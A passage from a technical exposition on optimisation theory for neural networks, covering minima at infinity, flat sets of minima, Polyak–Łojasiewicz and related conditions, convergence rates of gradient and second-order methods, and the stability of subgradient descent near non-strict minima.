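The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that also depends on the input. For softplus, the gate σ′ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For example, with c = 0, q = 1, w = (1, 0) and Δ = (0, 1), the pair approaches x₂σ′(x₁), which passes x₂ through when x₁ is large and blocks it when x₁ is very negative. At ε = 0.01 the outgoing weights are 50 and −50, and at ε = 0.001 they are 500 and −500.

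The two neurons lie symmetrically around w, so errors proportional to ε cancel, and the loss near the end of the channel is L₀ + hε² for some constant h. If h is positive, the loss falls as the neurons approach each other. The gap between the outgoing weights is A = a₁ − a₂ = q/ε, so the excess loss is hq²/A², the same form as the 1/x² example. Its slope shrinks as 1/A³, so under gradient flow A grows only as the fourth root of time. Doubling the outgoing weights multiplies the total training time by 16, and halving the excess loss multiplies it by four.

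That matches what Martinelli and colleagues saw. Their solver never came to rest in a channel, but it also never pushed 1/ε beyond a few hundred. To go further, they repeatedly halved ε while holding c, q, w and Δ fixed, then let gradient flow settle again. In a network with 81 parameters, the loss fell with every halving, while the other quantities settled to constant values. This is good numerical evidence for a minimum at infinity, but they have no general proof. They did analyze a four-parameter example with two erf neurons and infinitely many inputs, where the best solution lies at the end of a channel, so no finite weights attain the lowest loss.

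In the runs on one random function, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was higher in channels than at ordinary minima and kept growing, while the smallest stayed close to zero. A small change in w₁ changes the output in proportion to a₁, so the sharpness grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η is stable only when the sharpness is below about 2/η, so ε cannot shrink much below a multiple of √η. In the erf example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both reached the entrance to a channel and got stuck there. Someone inspecting the result would see finite weights, a steady loss and an eigenvalue near zero, and would probably call it a flat minimum.

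### Duplicated neurons that stay duplicated

Some runs reach an exactly flat set. In a separate experiment, Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five neurons, without biases, on a target with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs converged to a segment of minima on a duplication line. Networks of different sizes ended at identical losses, as expected if the larger ones compute the same functions as the smaller ones.

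Adding biases made these segments nearly disappear. A segment of minima exists only if all the eigenvalues of the matrix M from the previous section have the same sign, and a bias adds another eigenvalue that must share that sign. With several outputs or several layers, a second matrix must also be exactly zero. Henning Petzka and Cristian Sminchisescu argued in 2021 that this is very unlikely in practice. Most practical networks have biases, several outputs or several layers, so a pair of nearly identical neurons in a trained network with smooth activations is more likely to be in a channel than on a flat segment.

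### ReLU networks

The evidence for channels in ReLU networks is much thinner. The expansion in ε assumes a smooth activation, and Martinelli and colleagues note that with finite data the kinks can create cusps where gradient flow gets stuck. The cusps disappear with infinitely many inputs, and for that case they construct an example. The target equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A pair of ReLU neurons can approximate it by

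[ReLU(x₁ + εx₂) − ReLU(x₁)]/ε.

The output is correct except on a thin wedge of inputs between the two kinks. The target jumps at x₁ = 0, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so the loss falls towards zero as ε shrinks without ever reaching it.

With a finite training set, the same channel becomes exactly flat at finite weights. Once ε is so small that no example lies in the wedge, the two neurons are either both on or both off for each example. The output on each example is then exactly x₂ or 0, so shrinking ε further doesn't change the loss.

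ReLU networks also commonly finish training with neurons that are off or on for every example, and these neurons have exactly flat directions of their own. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, 2026) trained ReLU networks on 10,000 examples labelled by small teacher networks. In many of the runs that missed the global minimum, a neuron's kink had moved past the edge of the data. In their model of a single neuron with infinitely many normally distributed inputs and an outgoing weight that is always optimal, the kink sometimes moves far out but always returns, and the network reaches the global minimum. With finite data, a kink that moves past the last example can leave the neuron off for every example, with no gradient to bring it back.

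### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum to reach

A more familiar kind of minimum at infinity occurs in classification. For one example with label 1 and network output p, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵖ). Its slope, −1/(1 + eᵖ), is never zero, so the loss keeps falling as p grows. At p = 10, the loss, the size of the slope and the curvature are all about 0.000045. If p itself follows gradient flow, it grows like the logarithm of time, so getting from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as getting to 10.

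The same applies to any data set that the network can separate, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly. Starting from such weights, doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the outputs and lowers the cross-entropy loss on every example. Such weights are therefore never a minimum, and training with this loss on such data can't converge to a point in a zero-loss set.

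Kühn and Rosenow point out that high confidence shrinks the curvature late in training, so a confident classifier has many tiny eigenvalues for a reason unrelated to flat sets. Along channels, by contrast, the sharpness grows and the loss usually tends to a positive value. Channels can also occur outside classification, and only the weights of the neurons involved have to diverge.

### How to test for exact flatness

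One test is to take steps along the suspected direction and, after each step, minimise the loss again over the remaining weights with the position along that direction held fixed. The loss then returns to its old value on a flat set, stays above it at a strict minimum, and drops slightly below it in a channel. Minimising again is necessary because flat sets usually bend, so a straight step can leave them. On the hyperbola aw = 1, for example, moving from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) gives a loss of ½t⁴, which rises just as it would at a strict minimum.

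A quicker check for two nearly identical neurons is to move an amount t of outgoing weight from one to the other. If their incoming weights are the same, the network's output doesn't change. In a channel, it changes by about 2εt(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), which is easy to detect even when the loss looks constant.

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues prove in *SAD Neural Networks* that, under gradient flow with common smooth activations, the weights either converge to a critical point or grow without bound while the loss approaches a limiting value. Weight norms that level off therefore suggest a finite minimum, while norms that keep rising slowly suggest a minimum at infinity. Large norms alone don't distinguish the two, because the hyperbola contains minima with arbitrarily large weights.

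| | Flat set of minima | Channel | Cross-entropy, separable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms | level off | keep growing | keep growing |
| Sharpness | levels off | grows | shrinks once outputs are confident |
| Loss | stops falling | falls towards a limit, usually positive | falls towards zero |

If the norms are ambiguous, gradient flow has to run for longer, with the loss measured at times spaced by a constant factor, such as t, 4t and 16t. In a channel, the excess loss shrinks as one over the square root of time, so the loss should drop half as much between 4t and 16t as between t and 4t. Near a flat set with the Morse–Bott property, the excess loss shrinks exponentially, so the second drop should be practically zero. The comparison is meaningful only if both drops are well above rounding error.

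Sandbrink and colleagues integrate gradient flow for up to two hours per network, then run a second-order optimiser for up to two more hours. They classify the result as a strict minimum if the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is above 0.00001, and otherwise as a non-strict critical point or a saddle region. This test can't distinguish flat sets from channels, where the smallest eigenvalue can be positive but far below the threshold. It also can't identify strict minima in ReLU networks, because rescaling forces a zero eigenvalue at every minimum where the Hessian exists.

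## How fast does gradient descent converge when minima are not isolated?

Textbook proofs that gradient descent converges quickly assume every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum is positive. A minimum on a flat set has at least one zero eigenvalue, so the proofs don't cover it. Gradient descent can still converge quickly there if the loss curves upward in every direction that leads off the set.

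### When a zero eigenvalue slows training

Gradient descent converges linearly if each step shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. On x², with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x falls from 1 to 0.035 in 15 steps.

On x⁴, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero, covering the same distance takes about 1,000 steps. The slope 4x³ shrinks much faster than the distance x, so each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Convergence is sublinear, with x roughly proportional to 1/√k after k steps, so halving x again takes three times as many steps as training has already used. Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose its steps, usually converges much faster than linearly, but here it only multiplies x by 2/3 per step.

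The Hessian of the one-neuron loss ½(aw − 1)² also has a zero eigenvalue at every point of the hyperbola aw = 1. Yet near (1, 1), a gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies the error aw − 1 by about 0.8, the same factor by which it shrinks x on the loss x². The zero eigenvalue does not slow convergence here because the loss is constant along the hyperbola, whereas x⁴ rises in its direction of zero curvature and gradient descent still has to reduce the loss there.

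### Conditions that allow many minima

Let E be the excess loss at θ, meaning the loss minus its value at the nearby minima. Let D be the distance from θ to the nearest of these minima. Three conditions, each with a positive constant μ, replace the assumption of positive curvature in every direction:

| Condition | Requirement for all θ near the minimum |
|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) | ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μE |
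| Error bound | ‖∇L‖ ≥ μD |
| Quadratic growth | E ≥ ½μD² |

All three inequalities hold with equality for the parabola ½μx², but they all fail for x⁴. For example, the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss for x⁴ is 16x², which tends to zero as x approaches the minimum.

Where the PL condition holds, the gradient can be zero only if the excess loss is zero, so that region contains no saddles or worse minima. The condition doesn't involve the distance to a minimum, so we can check it without knowing where the minima are.

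Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the PL condition in 1963. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recount how they revived it in 2016 while looking for the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly when fitting a linear model by least squares, a problem that can have infinitely many solutions. The PL condition gave a shorter proof than the many other conditions then in use and was weaker than nearly all of them. It isn't always easy to verify, however. The sum of two PL functions need not be PL, so showing that the loss on each training example is PL doesn't show that the average loss is also PL.

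### Why the conditions are equivalent

Rebjock and Boumal prove that PL, the error bound, quadratic growth and the Morse–Bott property are equivalent near a minimum if the loss has continuous second derivatives. Deriving one from another may shrink the neighbourhood where the condition holds and lower μ by an arbitrarily small amount.

Most of the proof consists of approximating the loss near its minima by a quadratic. The vector v from the nearest minimum to θ is perpendicular to the set of minima. If H is the Hessian at that nearest minimum, then E is about ½vᵀHv and the gradient is about Hv.

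- If the Morse–Bott property holds with curvature at least μ across the set, then vᵀHv ≥ μ‖v‖², which is quadratic growth.
- Quadratic growth in turn forces the curvature across the set to be at least μ, so ‖Hv‖ ≥ μ‖v‖, which is the error bound.
- Since vᵀHv is at most ‖v‖·‖Hv‖, the excess loss is at most about ½‖v‖·‖∇L‖. The error bound says that ‖v‖ ≤ ‖∇L‖/μ, and substituting this gives PL.

Proving the converse, that PL implies Morse–Bott, is harder because we must show that the minima form a smooth surface. Suppose the Hessian at a minimum has a positive eigenvalue λ. A small step t along its eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λt² and gives a gradient of length about λt. PL then requires λ²t² ≥ μλt², so λ ≥ μ, and no eigenvalue at a minimum lies between 0 and μ. Because eigenvalues change continuously, the number of positive ones, k, is the same at all nearby minima.

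The gradient has k components along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. By the implicit function theorem, the nearby points where these components vanish form a smooth surface. Under PL, almost all of the gradient lies in these components, so the whole gradient vanishes on the surface. Every point on the surface is then a minimum, so the surface is the set of minima.

PL rules out minima that cross like the two axes only if the loss has continuous second derivatives. The function x²y²/(x²+y²), with value 0 at the origin, satisfies PL everywhere with μ = ½, but its minima are the two axes. The curvature across each axis is 2 right up to the origin. A function with continuous second derivatives and the same minima would be at its minimum along both axes, so all its second derivatives would be zero at the crossing and its curvature nearby would be close to zero. This happens with u²v²,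 so PL fails near its crossing.

Quadratic growth also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges to the minimum when the loss lacks continuous second derivatives. The function 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|) is always at least x², but it has other local minima arbitrarily close to 0, where gradient descent can stop.

### From PL to a linear rate

Suppose that no curvature of the loss exceeds K in the region where training takes place. A gradient step of size η then changes the loss by at most

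−η‖∇L‖² + ½Kη²‖∇L‖².

The first term is the decrease that the slope promises, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. With η = 1/K, the loss falls by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K). PL says that ‖∇L‖² is at least 2μE, so the loss falls by at least (μ/K)E. Therefore

E after the step ≤ (1 − μ/K) · E before the step.

After k steps the excess loss E is at most (1 − μ/K)ᵏ times its starting value. The proof does not use any particular minimum, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also stresses that the minimum need not be unique. In gradient flow, E falls at the rate ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μE, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

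The ratio K/μ, called the condition number, determines how useful the guarantee is. Reducing the excess loss by a factor of a million takes at most about 1,400 steps if the ratio is 100, and at most about 14 million if the ratio is a million. Karimi and colleagues report an early criticism by the optimisation researcher Francis Bach that μ may be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the linear rate is worse than the sublinear rate already known for convex functions. However, researchers have since argued that PL is also necessary for gradient descent to converge linearly, so no weaker condition would guarantee a linear rate.

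### Why the weights settle at one point

The weights may not converge even when the loss keeps falling. They could keep moving along the flat set, and for some contrived functions gradient descent does approach a continuum of points without converging to any one of them. The PL condition rules this out because it bounds the total distance the weights can travel.

In gradient flow the weights move at speed ‖∇L‖. The square root of the excess loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√E), and since ‖∇L‖ ≥ √(2μE), this is at least √(μ/2) times the speed. The excess loss can't fall below zero, so the whole path is no longer than

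√(2E₀/μ),

where E₀ is the starting excess loss. For gradient descent with steps of at most 1/K, the same argument gives a bound twice as large. A path of finite length has an endpoint, so the weights converge to a single minimum.

The bound also shows that PL implies quadratic growth, D² ≤ 2E₀/μ, because the distance D to the nearest minimum can't exceed the length of a path that ends at one. PL only has to hold locally, because if training starts close enough to a minimum, the path is too short to leave the neighbourhood where PL holds.

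Gradient descent usually doesn't end at the minimum nearest to its starting point. The PL condition doesn't require the negative gradient to point towards the nearest minimum. Karimi and colleagues construct a two-dimensional function, which they call the "toilet flush", on which gradient descent converges linearly even though its steps sometimes point away from the solution.

An algorithm can lower the loss with every small step and still get no closer to a minimum. For example, the minima of eˣy² are the points with y = 0. Starting from a point with y ≠ 0, repeatedly replacing (x, y) by (x − y², y) lowers this function at every step, and the steps are small when y is small. But y never changes, so the distance to the nearest minimum stays the same. Gradient descent avoids this problem because its steps follow the negative gradient, and PL gives a lower bound on the gradient's size in terms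 of the remaining loss.

### One neuron, and squared loss in general

For the one-neuron loss ½(aw − 1)² with positive w, the gradient is (aw − 1)(a, w), so

‖∇L‖² = (aw − 1)²(a² + w²) = 2(a² + w²)E.

PL therefore holds at each point with μ = a² + w², which on the hyperbola is also the sharpness. The condition number at each of these minima is 1, the best possible, so gradient descent converges quickly near any of them if the step size suits that minimum. With a step size of 0.0001, which is ideal at (100, 0.01), it would need about 3,500 steps to halve the error near (1, 1).

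μ is zero at the origin, which is a saddle if we drop the ReLU, and gradient descent is slow nearby. Starting from a = w = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, the weights take about 40 steps to reach 0.5, and the loss barely changes for most of that time.

The same calculation works for any squared loss. With r the vector of errors and J the Jacobian of the n training outputs, the gradient is Jᵀr/n, so

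‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/n² ≥ λ_min(JJᵀ)·‖r‖²/n² = 2·(λ_min(JJᵀ)/n)·L.

PL holds with μ = λ_min(JJᵀ)/n, where λ_min(JJᵀ) is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Each entry of JJᵀ is the dot product of the output's gradients on two training examples. The smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when J has rank n, which is also the condition that made the zero-loss set a smooth surface of dimension d − n. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) derive the same bound using singular values in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*.

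μ is small when the network's output gradients on two examples are nearly parallel. Suppose the two gradients have length 1 and their dot product is 0.99. The eigenvalues of JJᵀ are then 1.99 and 0.01, so the condition number is 199. Gradient descent quickly removes the error that the two examples share but needs hundreds of steps to fit the difference between them.

PL can still hold if J has rank below n. For example, if a training example appears twice with the same label, JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue, but the two errors are always equal, so the error vector has no component along the corresponding eigenvector. More generally, Rebjock and Boumal show that the Morse–Bott property holds at exact fits whenever the rank of J is constant nearby. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of JJᵀ then determines the convergence rate.

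### How width keeps the constant positive

A positive μ at the starting weights isn't enough, because J changes during training. In a very wide network, J changes so little that μ stays positive until the loss reaches zero.

A network of m linear neurons with output (1/√m) Σ aⱼwⱼ and the single training point (1, 1) shows how. Here μ = ‖θ‖²/m, so μ is zero only when all the weights are zero. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, ‖θ‖² is about 2m, so μ starts near 2. The starting loss averages about 1, so the path bound √(2E₀/μ) is also about 1. With m = 10,000, the all-zero point is about 141 away from the starting weights, and μ stays above 1.9 within a distance of 2 of the start. Gradient flow therefore reaches zero loss long before μ can change much. With m = 1, the all-zero point is typically only about 1.4 away, and the argument gives no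 guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to deep networks. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) describes this for a fixed data set in which no two inputs are parallel. As the hidden layers widen, the outputs become almost linear in the weights within any fixed distance of the random starting point, so J is nearly constant and PL holds throughout that region. The result covers training in which the weights stay close to their starting values, which isn't true of all networks. According to Karimi and colleagues, the early proofs needed large widths, squared error and an exact fit, and later work has relaxed each requirement.

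When the network can fit every example exactly, gradient descent keeps its linear convergence rate even if each step uses only a random subset of the data. The gradient of every example is zero at an exact fit, so the sampling noise disappears as the weights approach the minimum.

### Łojasiewicz's theorem

PL often fails, as it does for x⁴, but a weaker inequality holds very generally. Łojasiewicz proved that, for any analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series near every point), every critical point has a neighbourhood where

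‖∇L‖ ≥ c·|E|ˢ

for some c > 0 and some exponent s with ½ ≤ s < 1, where E is now the loss relative to the critical point. PL is the case s = ½. For x⁴ the gradient is 4x³ = 4(x⁴)^¾, so s = ¾.

The path-length argument still works with E¹⁻ˢ in place of √E, so every gradient flow trajectory on an analytic loss either converges to a single point or goes off to infinity, however degenerate the minima are. This result applies to squared error with tanh or softplus networks but not to ReLU networks. The channels to infinity described in the previous section are examples of the second outcome.

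When s is above ½, gradient descent still converges, but more slowly. The excess loss is at most a constant times t^(−1/(2s−1)), which is 1/t² for x⁴. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) proves that such slow rates are unavoidable for deterministic methods that use only gradients. For losses with the same exponent as x⁴, these methods need on the order of 1/√ε steps in the worst case to reach an excess loss of ε, and gradient descent achieves this.

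Rebjock and Boumal show that if the Hessian changes at a bounded rate, any minimum that satisfies Łojasiewicz's inequality with an exponent below 2/3 also satisfies PL, which leaves a gap between the fast and slow cases.

### Momentum

Nesterov's accelerated method takes each gradient step from a point slightly ahead of the current weights, in the direction of the last move. On functions whose curvature is at least μ in every direction, it needs a number of steps proportional to √(K/μ), compared with K/μ for gradient descent.

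The PL condition alone doesn't allow this speed-up. Yue, Fang and Lin (2022) prove in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* that any method that uses only gradients needs on the order of (K/μ)·log(1/ε) gradient evaluations on some PL functions. Gradient descent is therefore optimal for the class as a whole, up to a constant factor.

Close to the minima of a loss with continuous second derivatives, acceleration returns. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions*, prove that with the best parameters each step there multiplies the distance to the final point by about 1 − 2√μ/√(3K + μ). The best factor for gradient descent is (K − μ)/(K + μ). The resulting number of steps to shrink the distance a million-fold is roughly:

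| K/μ | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 690 | 113 |
| 10,000 | 69,000 | 1,190 |

The two results are compatible because the lower bound concerns the whole descent on the hardest PL functions, while the faster rate applies only once the weights are near the flat set. There the loss is almost quadratic in the directions perpendicular to the set and almost constant along it. Feng and Yuan first prove that the method converges linearly at some rate, then analyse it close to its limit. In the perpendicular directions the method behaves as it would at a strict minimum, and along the set the leftover momentum decays to zero. In their experiments the minima formed a sphere in 10 dimensions, with up to 100,000 further weights and condition numbers up to about 100,000, and the measured rates matched the formula.

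### Methods that use the Hessian

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so its steps can be very large when some eigenvalues are close to zero. Rebjock and Boumal give the example ½(x² + 1)y², whose minima form the line y = 0 and have the Morse–Bott property. The determinant of its Hessian is y²(1 − 3x²), so the Hessian is singular along the lines x = ±1/√3. From a point close to one of these lines and 0.01 from the minima, a single Newton step can land about 67 from where it started.

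Cubic regularisation fixes this by adding a penalty on the cube of the step length, which keeps the steps short near the minima. Under PL it converges quadratically, meaning that the distance to the minima after each step is roughly a constant times the square of the distance before it. Rebjock and Boumal prove that this still holds when the algorithm computes each step only approximately, as it must in practice.

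Trust-region methods, which minimise a quadratic model of the loss within a fixed radius, are less reliable. If the loss were convex near a set of minima, the set would be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart, so a curved set always has points of negative curvature nearby. For example, the minima of (x² + y² − 1)² form the unit circle, and at (0, 0.999) the curvature in the x direction is about −0.008. The quadratic model keeps decreasing in that direction, so its exact minimiser lies on the edge of the trusted region, however close the current point is to the circle. With a radius of 0.5, the proposed step has length 0.5. The algorithm would reject this step because it raises the loss, but could accept it if the function were different away from the circle, so starting near a minimum no longer guarantees staying near it.

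An approximate solver avoids the problem. Rebjock and Boumal prove that the method converges linearly under PL if it minimises its model only along the negative gradient. Common implementations start from this step, improve on it, and converge faster than linearly.

### Removing directions

If we know part of the structure of a solution in advance, we can build it into the network and train fewer weights. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2025), in *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings*, study when this speeds up training. They split the weights into two groups and express the second as a function of the first, for example by fixing a classifier's last layer to a pattern known to be optimal.

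Excluding the directions of highest and lowest positive curvature improves the condition number. For example, the loss ½(100u² + 10v² + z²) has condition number 100, but if we know that u and z are zero at the solution, only 10v² remains and the condition number is 1. Removing flat directions alone doesn't improve it, because a direction with zero curvature affects neither K nor μ. On the hyperbola, the condition number is already 1.

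Markou and colleagues prove that the condition number strictly improves if the reduced set of weights is not aligned with the direction of either the largest or the smallest eigenvalue, and gaps separate these two eigenvalues from the rest. If the mapping is curved, it must also add little curvature. The guarantee applies to a version of gradient descent that corrects for how the mapping stretches distances, and ordinary gradient descent may gain less or nothing. The analysis is local and leaves out the computation needed for the mapping, which can be large when the mapping is the solution of an optimisation problem.

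### Where the guarantees stop

PL can't hold over the whole weight space of a standard neural network, because the loss has saddles. Boumal and colleagues show that any infinitely differentiable function that satisfies PL globally is a constant plus a sum of squares, and that its minima form one connected set, which is a single point if it is bounded. Without its ReLU, the one-neuron loss has minima on both branches of the hyperbola, which are disconnected, so it can't satisfy PL globally.

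Some simple convex losses also fail to satisfy PL globally. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, gives a standard form of logistic regression as an example. This loss does satisfy a weaker condition, which Sontag shows leads to the same sum-of-squares form.

Local PL does not depend on how low the loss is at the minimum. The spurious minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues found has the Morse–Bott property, so gradient descent that starts near it converges linearly to a loss of 0.0042 instead of zero.

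The rate also no longer holds where the Jacobian loses rank. If we drop the ReLU from the one-neuron example and set the label to 0, the loss is ½(aw)², and its minima are the two axes. Under gradient flow from a = 1 and w = 0.1, w halves in about 0.7 units of time. From a = w = 0.1, both weights move toward the origin, where the axes cross and μ is zero. The first halving takes 150 units of time, and each later one takes four times as long as the one before.

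At a kink of ReLU, PL can hold while the smoothness that the convergence proof also needs fails. Consider Josz's loss (x₂ReLU(x₁) + x₃ − 1)² near its minimum at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 1. PL holds with μ at least 2 wherever the gradient exists, but the largest curvature is 2 on the side where the neuron is off and 202 on the side where it is on. A step size of ½ is ideal on the first side and about 50 times too large on the second. The linear rate is safe only if the whole path stays inside one activation region. The path-length bound guarantees this when training starts close enough to a minimum in the region's interior.

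## Can gradient descent drift away from a non-strict minimum?

Gradient descent can drift away from a non-strict minimum, but only on some losses. On a smooth loss, weights that start close to a minimum stay close to it if the steps are small enough, whether or not the minimum is strict. On a loss with kinks, such as the absolute error, the gradient may not shrink as the weights approach the flat set. Every step then overshoots the set, and the bouncing carries the weights along it, sometimes to a place where the loss can fall again.

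### Stable minima

*Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size* (Josz and Lai, 2022) adapts a notion of stability from dynamical systems theory. A point is stable if, for any distance ε, gradient descent stays within ε of it forever when it starts close enough and uses a small enough constant step size. At a kink, where no gradient exists, the method uses a subgradient, which can be any slope between those on either side.

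A minimum can be stable even if gradient descent doesn't converge to it. On the loss |x| with step size 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.03 alternates between −0.07 and 0.03. It never reaches the minimum at 0, but it stays within 0.1 of it, and a smaller step size gives a smaller range.

Josz and Lai's results concern semi-algebraic losses, whose graphs a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. Squared, absolute and hinge losses of ReLU networks all qualify. For these losses:

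- Every stable point is a local minimum.
- Every strict minimum is stable, even at a kink.
- If the gradient exists everywhere and changes at a bounded rate near each point, every local minimum is stable.

The first two results are theirs, and the third follows from older work. The only case the three results leave open is non-strict minima of losses with kinks.

Some restriction on the loss is necessary. A one-variable function due to Rockafellar has slope 1 on one set and −1 on another, and both sets take up part of every interval. It has local minima in every interval, none of them stable. *Stability of first-order methods in tame optimization* (Lai, 2024) extends the first two results to a wider class of well-behaved functions and to gradient descent with momentum.

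### Sliding along the hyperbola

If the one-neuron network is instead trained with the absolute loss |aw − 1|, the minima for positive w are still the hyperbola aw = 1. The gradient with respect to (w, a) is (a, w) above the hyperbola and (−a, −w) below it. Its length, √(a² + w²), varies along the hyperbola but does not shrink to zero as the weights approach it.

A step of size α from above the hyperbola therefore subtracts αa from w and αw from a. If the weights land below the curve, the next step goes back up, adding α times the new a to w. But a is now smaller, so w doesn't fully recover:

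w − αa + α(a − αw) = (1 − α²)w.

Each pair of steps, one down and one back up, multiplies both a and w by 1 − α². Eventually the product aw falls low enough that the weights take an extra step upward. That step adds αa to w and αw to a, so it raises the smaller weight more. Over many steps, the larger weight falls and the smaller one rises.

The imbalance a² − w² gives the exact rate. The terms in 2αaw cancel for a step in either direction, which leaves

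new imbalance = (1 − α²) × old imbalance.

Suppose the weights start just off (2, ½), where the imbalance is about −3.75. With α = 0.1, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the imbalance is left after 100 steps, and the weights are bouncing around (1.38, 0.73). With α = 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 6,900 steps instead of 69. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it, so (1, 1) is the only stable point on this branch.

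With squared loss, the drift dies out because the gradient is proportional to the error e = aw − 1. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − α²e². Near (2, ½) with α = 0.1, each step also multiplies e by about 0.58, so if e starts at 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by only about 0.015% in total, however long training continues. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) finds that finite steps with squared loss also reduce the imbalance for a product of two weight vectors, but don't necessarily bring it to zero.

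### Why (1, 1) is stable

The point (1, 1) is stable although it isn't a strict minimum. In *Lyapunov stability of the Euler method*, Josz (2025) proves that a point is stable if it is a strict minimum of the loss plus a second quantity that never increases from one step to the next, as long as the steps are small. Here the second quantity is (a² − w²)². Adding it to the loss |aw − 1| gives a function that is zero at (1, 1) and positive at every other point nearby.

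With a constant step size the weights keep bouncing around (1, 1). To converge, the step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their squares add up to infinity. Two schedules that both start at 0.1 show the difference:

| Step sizes | Imbalance left after k steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, … | falls slowly towards 90% | 90% |
| 1/√100, 1/√101, 1/√102, … | 99/(99 + k) | 0 |

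Under the first schedule, the weights stop at an unbalanced point on the hyperbola because the steps become too small to move them further along it.

Dividing the gradient by its length causes the same drift even on a smooth loss, which has no kinks. Josz (2026) proves in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* that on (aw − 1)² this method almost always converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the least sharp minima, if the step sizes start small and shrink slowly enough.

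### A spurious minimum that training leaves

Drifting along the hyperbola never improves the fit. Josz and Lai (2022), in *Sufficient conditions for instability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, give an example where the drift leads out of a spurious minimum. A single ReLU neuron has two incoming weights x₁ and x₂ and an outgoing weight x₃. It must output 1 on the input (0, 1) and 0 on the input (1, 1). The loss is the sum of the absolute errors,

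|x₃ max(x₂, 0) − 1| + |x₃ max(x₁ + x₂, 0)|.

The weights (−1, 1, 1) fit both examples exactly. At (1, 1, 0) the neuron contributes nothing and the loss is 1. Near that point both examples switch the neuron on, and the loss simplifies to

- 1 + x₁x₃ if x₃ is positive,
- 1 + (x₁ + 2x₂)|x₃| if x₃ is negative.

With x₁ and x₂ close to 1, the loss rises on both sides of x₃ = 0. So (1, 1, 0) is a spurious minimum, lying in a two-dimensional flat set, the plane x₃ = 0. Any positive outgoing weight raises the loss because the neuron responds more strongly to the second example, whose target is 0, than to the first.

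In both formulas the derivative with respect to x₁ is |x₃|, so every step lowers x₁ by α|x₃|. Meanwhile the slope in x₃ is about 1 on one side of the plane and 3 on the other, so x₃ keeps jumping across zero without settling there. With α = 0.1 and a start at (1, 1, 0.01), the first steps are:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | −0.090 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.210 |
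| 3 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.982 | −0.082 |

After roughly a hundred steps x₁ becomes negative. The neuron now responds more strongly to the first example than to the second, and the loss 1 + x₁x₃ is below 1 for positive x₃, so the points of the plane x₃ = 0 are no longer minima here. Gradient descent lowers x₁ and raises x₃, each faster as the other grows in magnitude, until x₁ + x₂ is negative and the neuron is off for the second example. The loss is then |x₂x₃ − 1|, the same as in the previous example, and the weights end up bouncing around its minimum.

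Josz and Lai ran five trials from random points within a relative distance of 0.001 of the spurious minimum, with step sizes between 0.05 and 0.15. The weights moved away in all five, and the loss ended up near its global minimum of zero. The method has no randomness after the starting point is chosen, so noise didn't cause the escape.

### The general theorem

In both examples, some quantity changes in one direction at every step near the minimum. Josz and Lai's theorem generalizes this into a test for instability. It uses a Chetaev function, a continuous function of the weights that increases at every step while gradient descent remains near the minimum. In the ReLU example, this function is 1 − x₁. A continuous function is bounded on a small ball around the minimum, so if the increases add up to infinity, the weights must leave the ball.

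The theorem also assumes that the critical points near the minimum form a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space. Its conclusion holds if the Chetaev function increases by at least some fixed amount per step. For |aw − 1| near (2, ½), the function a² − w² qualifies, because it rises by about 0.0375 per step at α = 0.1.

Often the increase is only proportional to some power of the distance from the flat set, as with α|x₃| in the ReLU example. The increases could then fade away if the weights converged to the set. Two further conditions prevent this:

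- **The gradient is large compared with the distance.** The distance to the flat set must be at most a constant times the gradient's length raised to some power θ greater than 1. Close to the set, a step is then much longer than the distance, so it lands farther away than it started.
- **The gradient points mostly across the set.** Its component parallel to the set must shrink at least in proportion to the distance. This is the Verdier condition.

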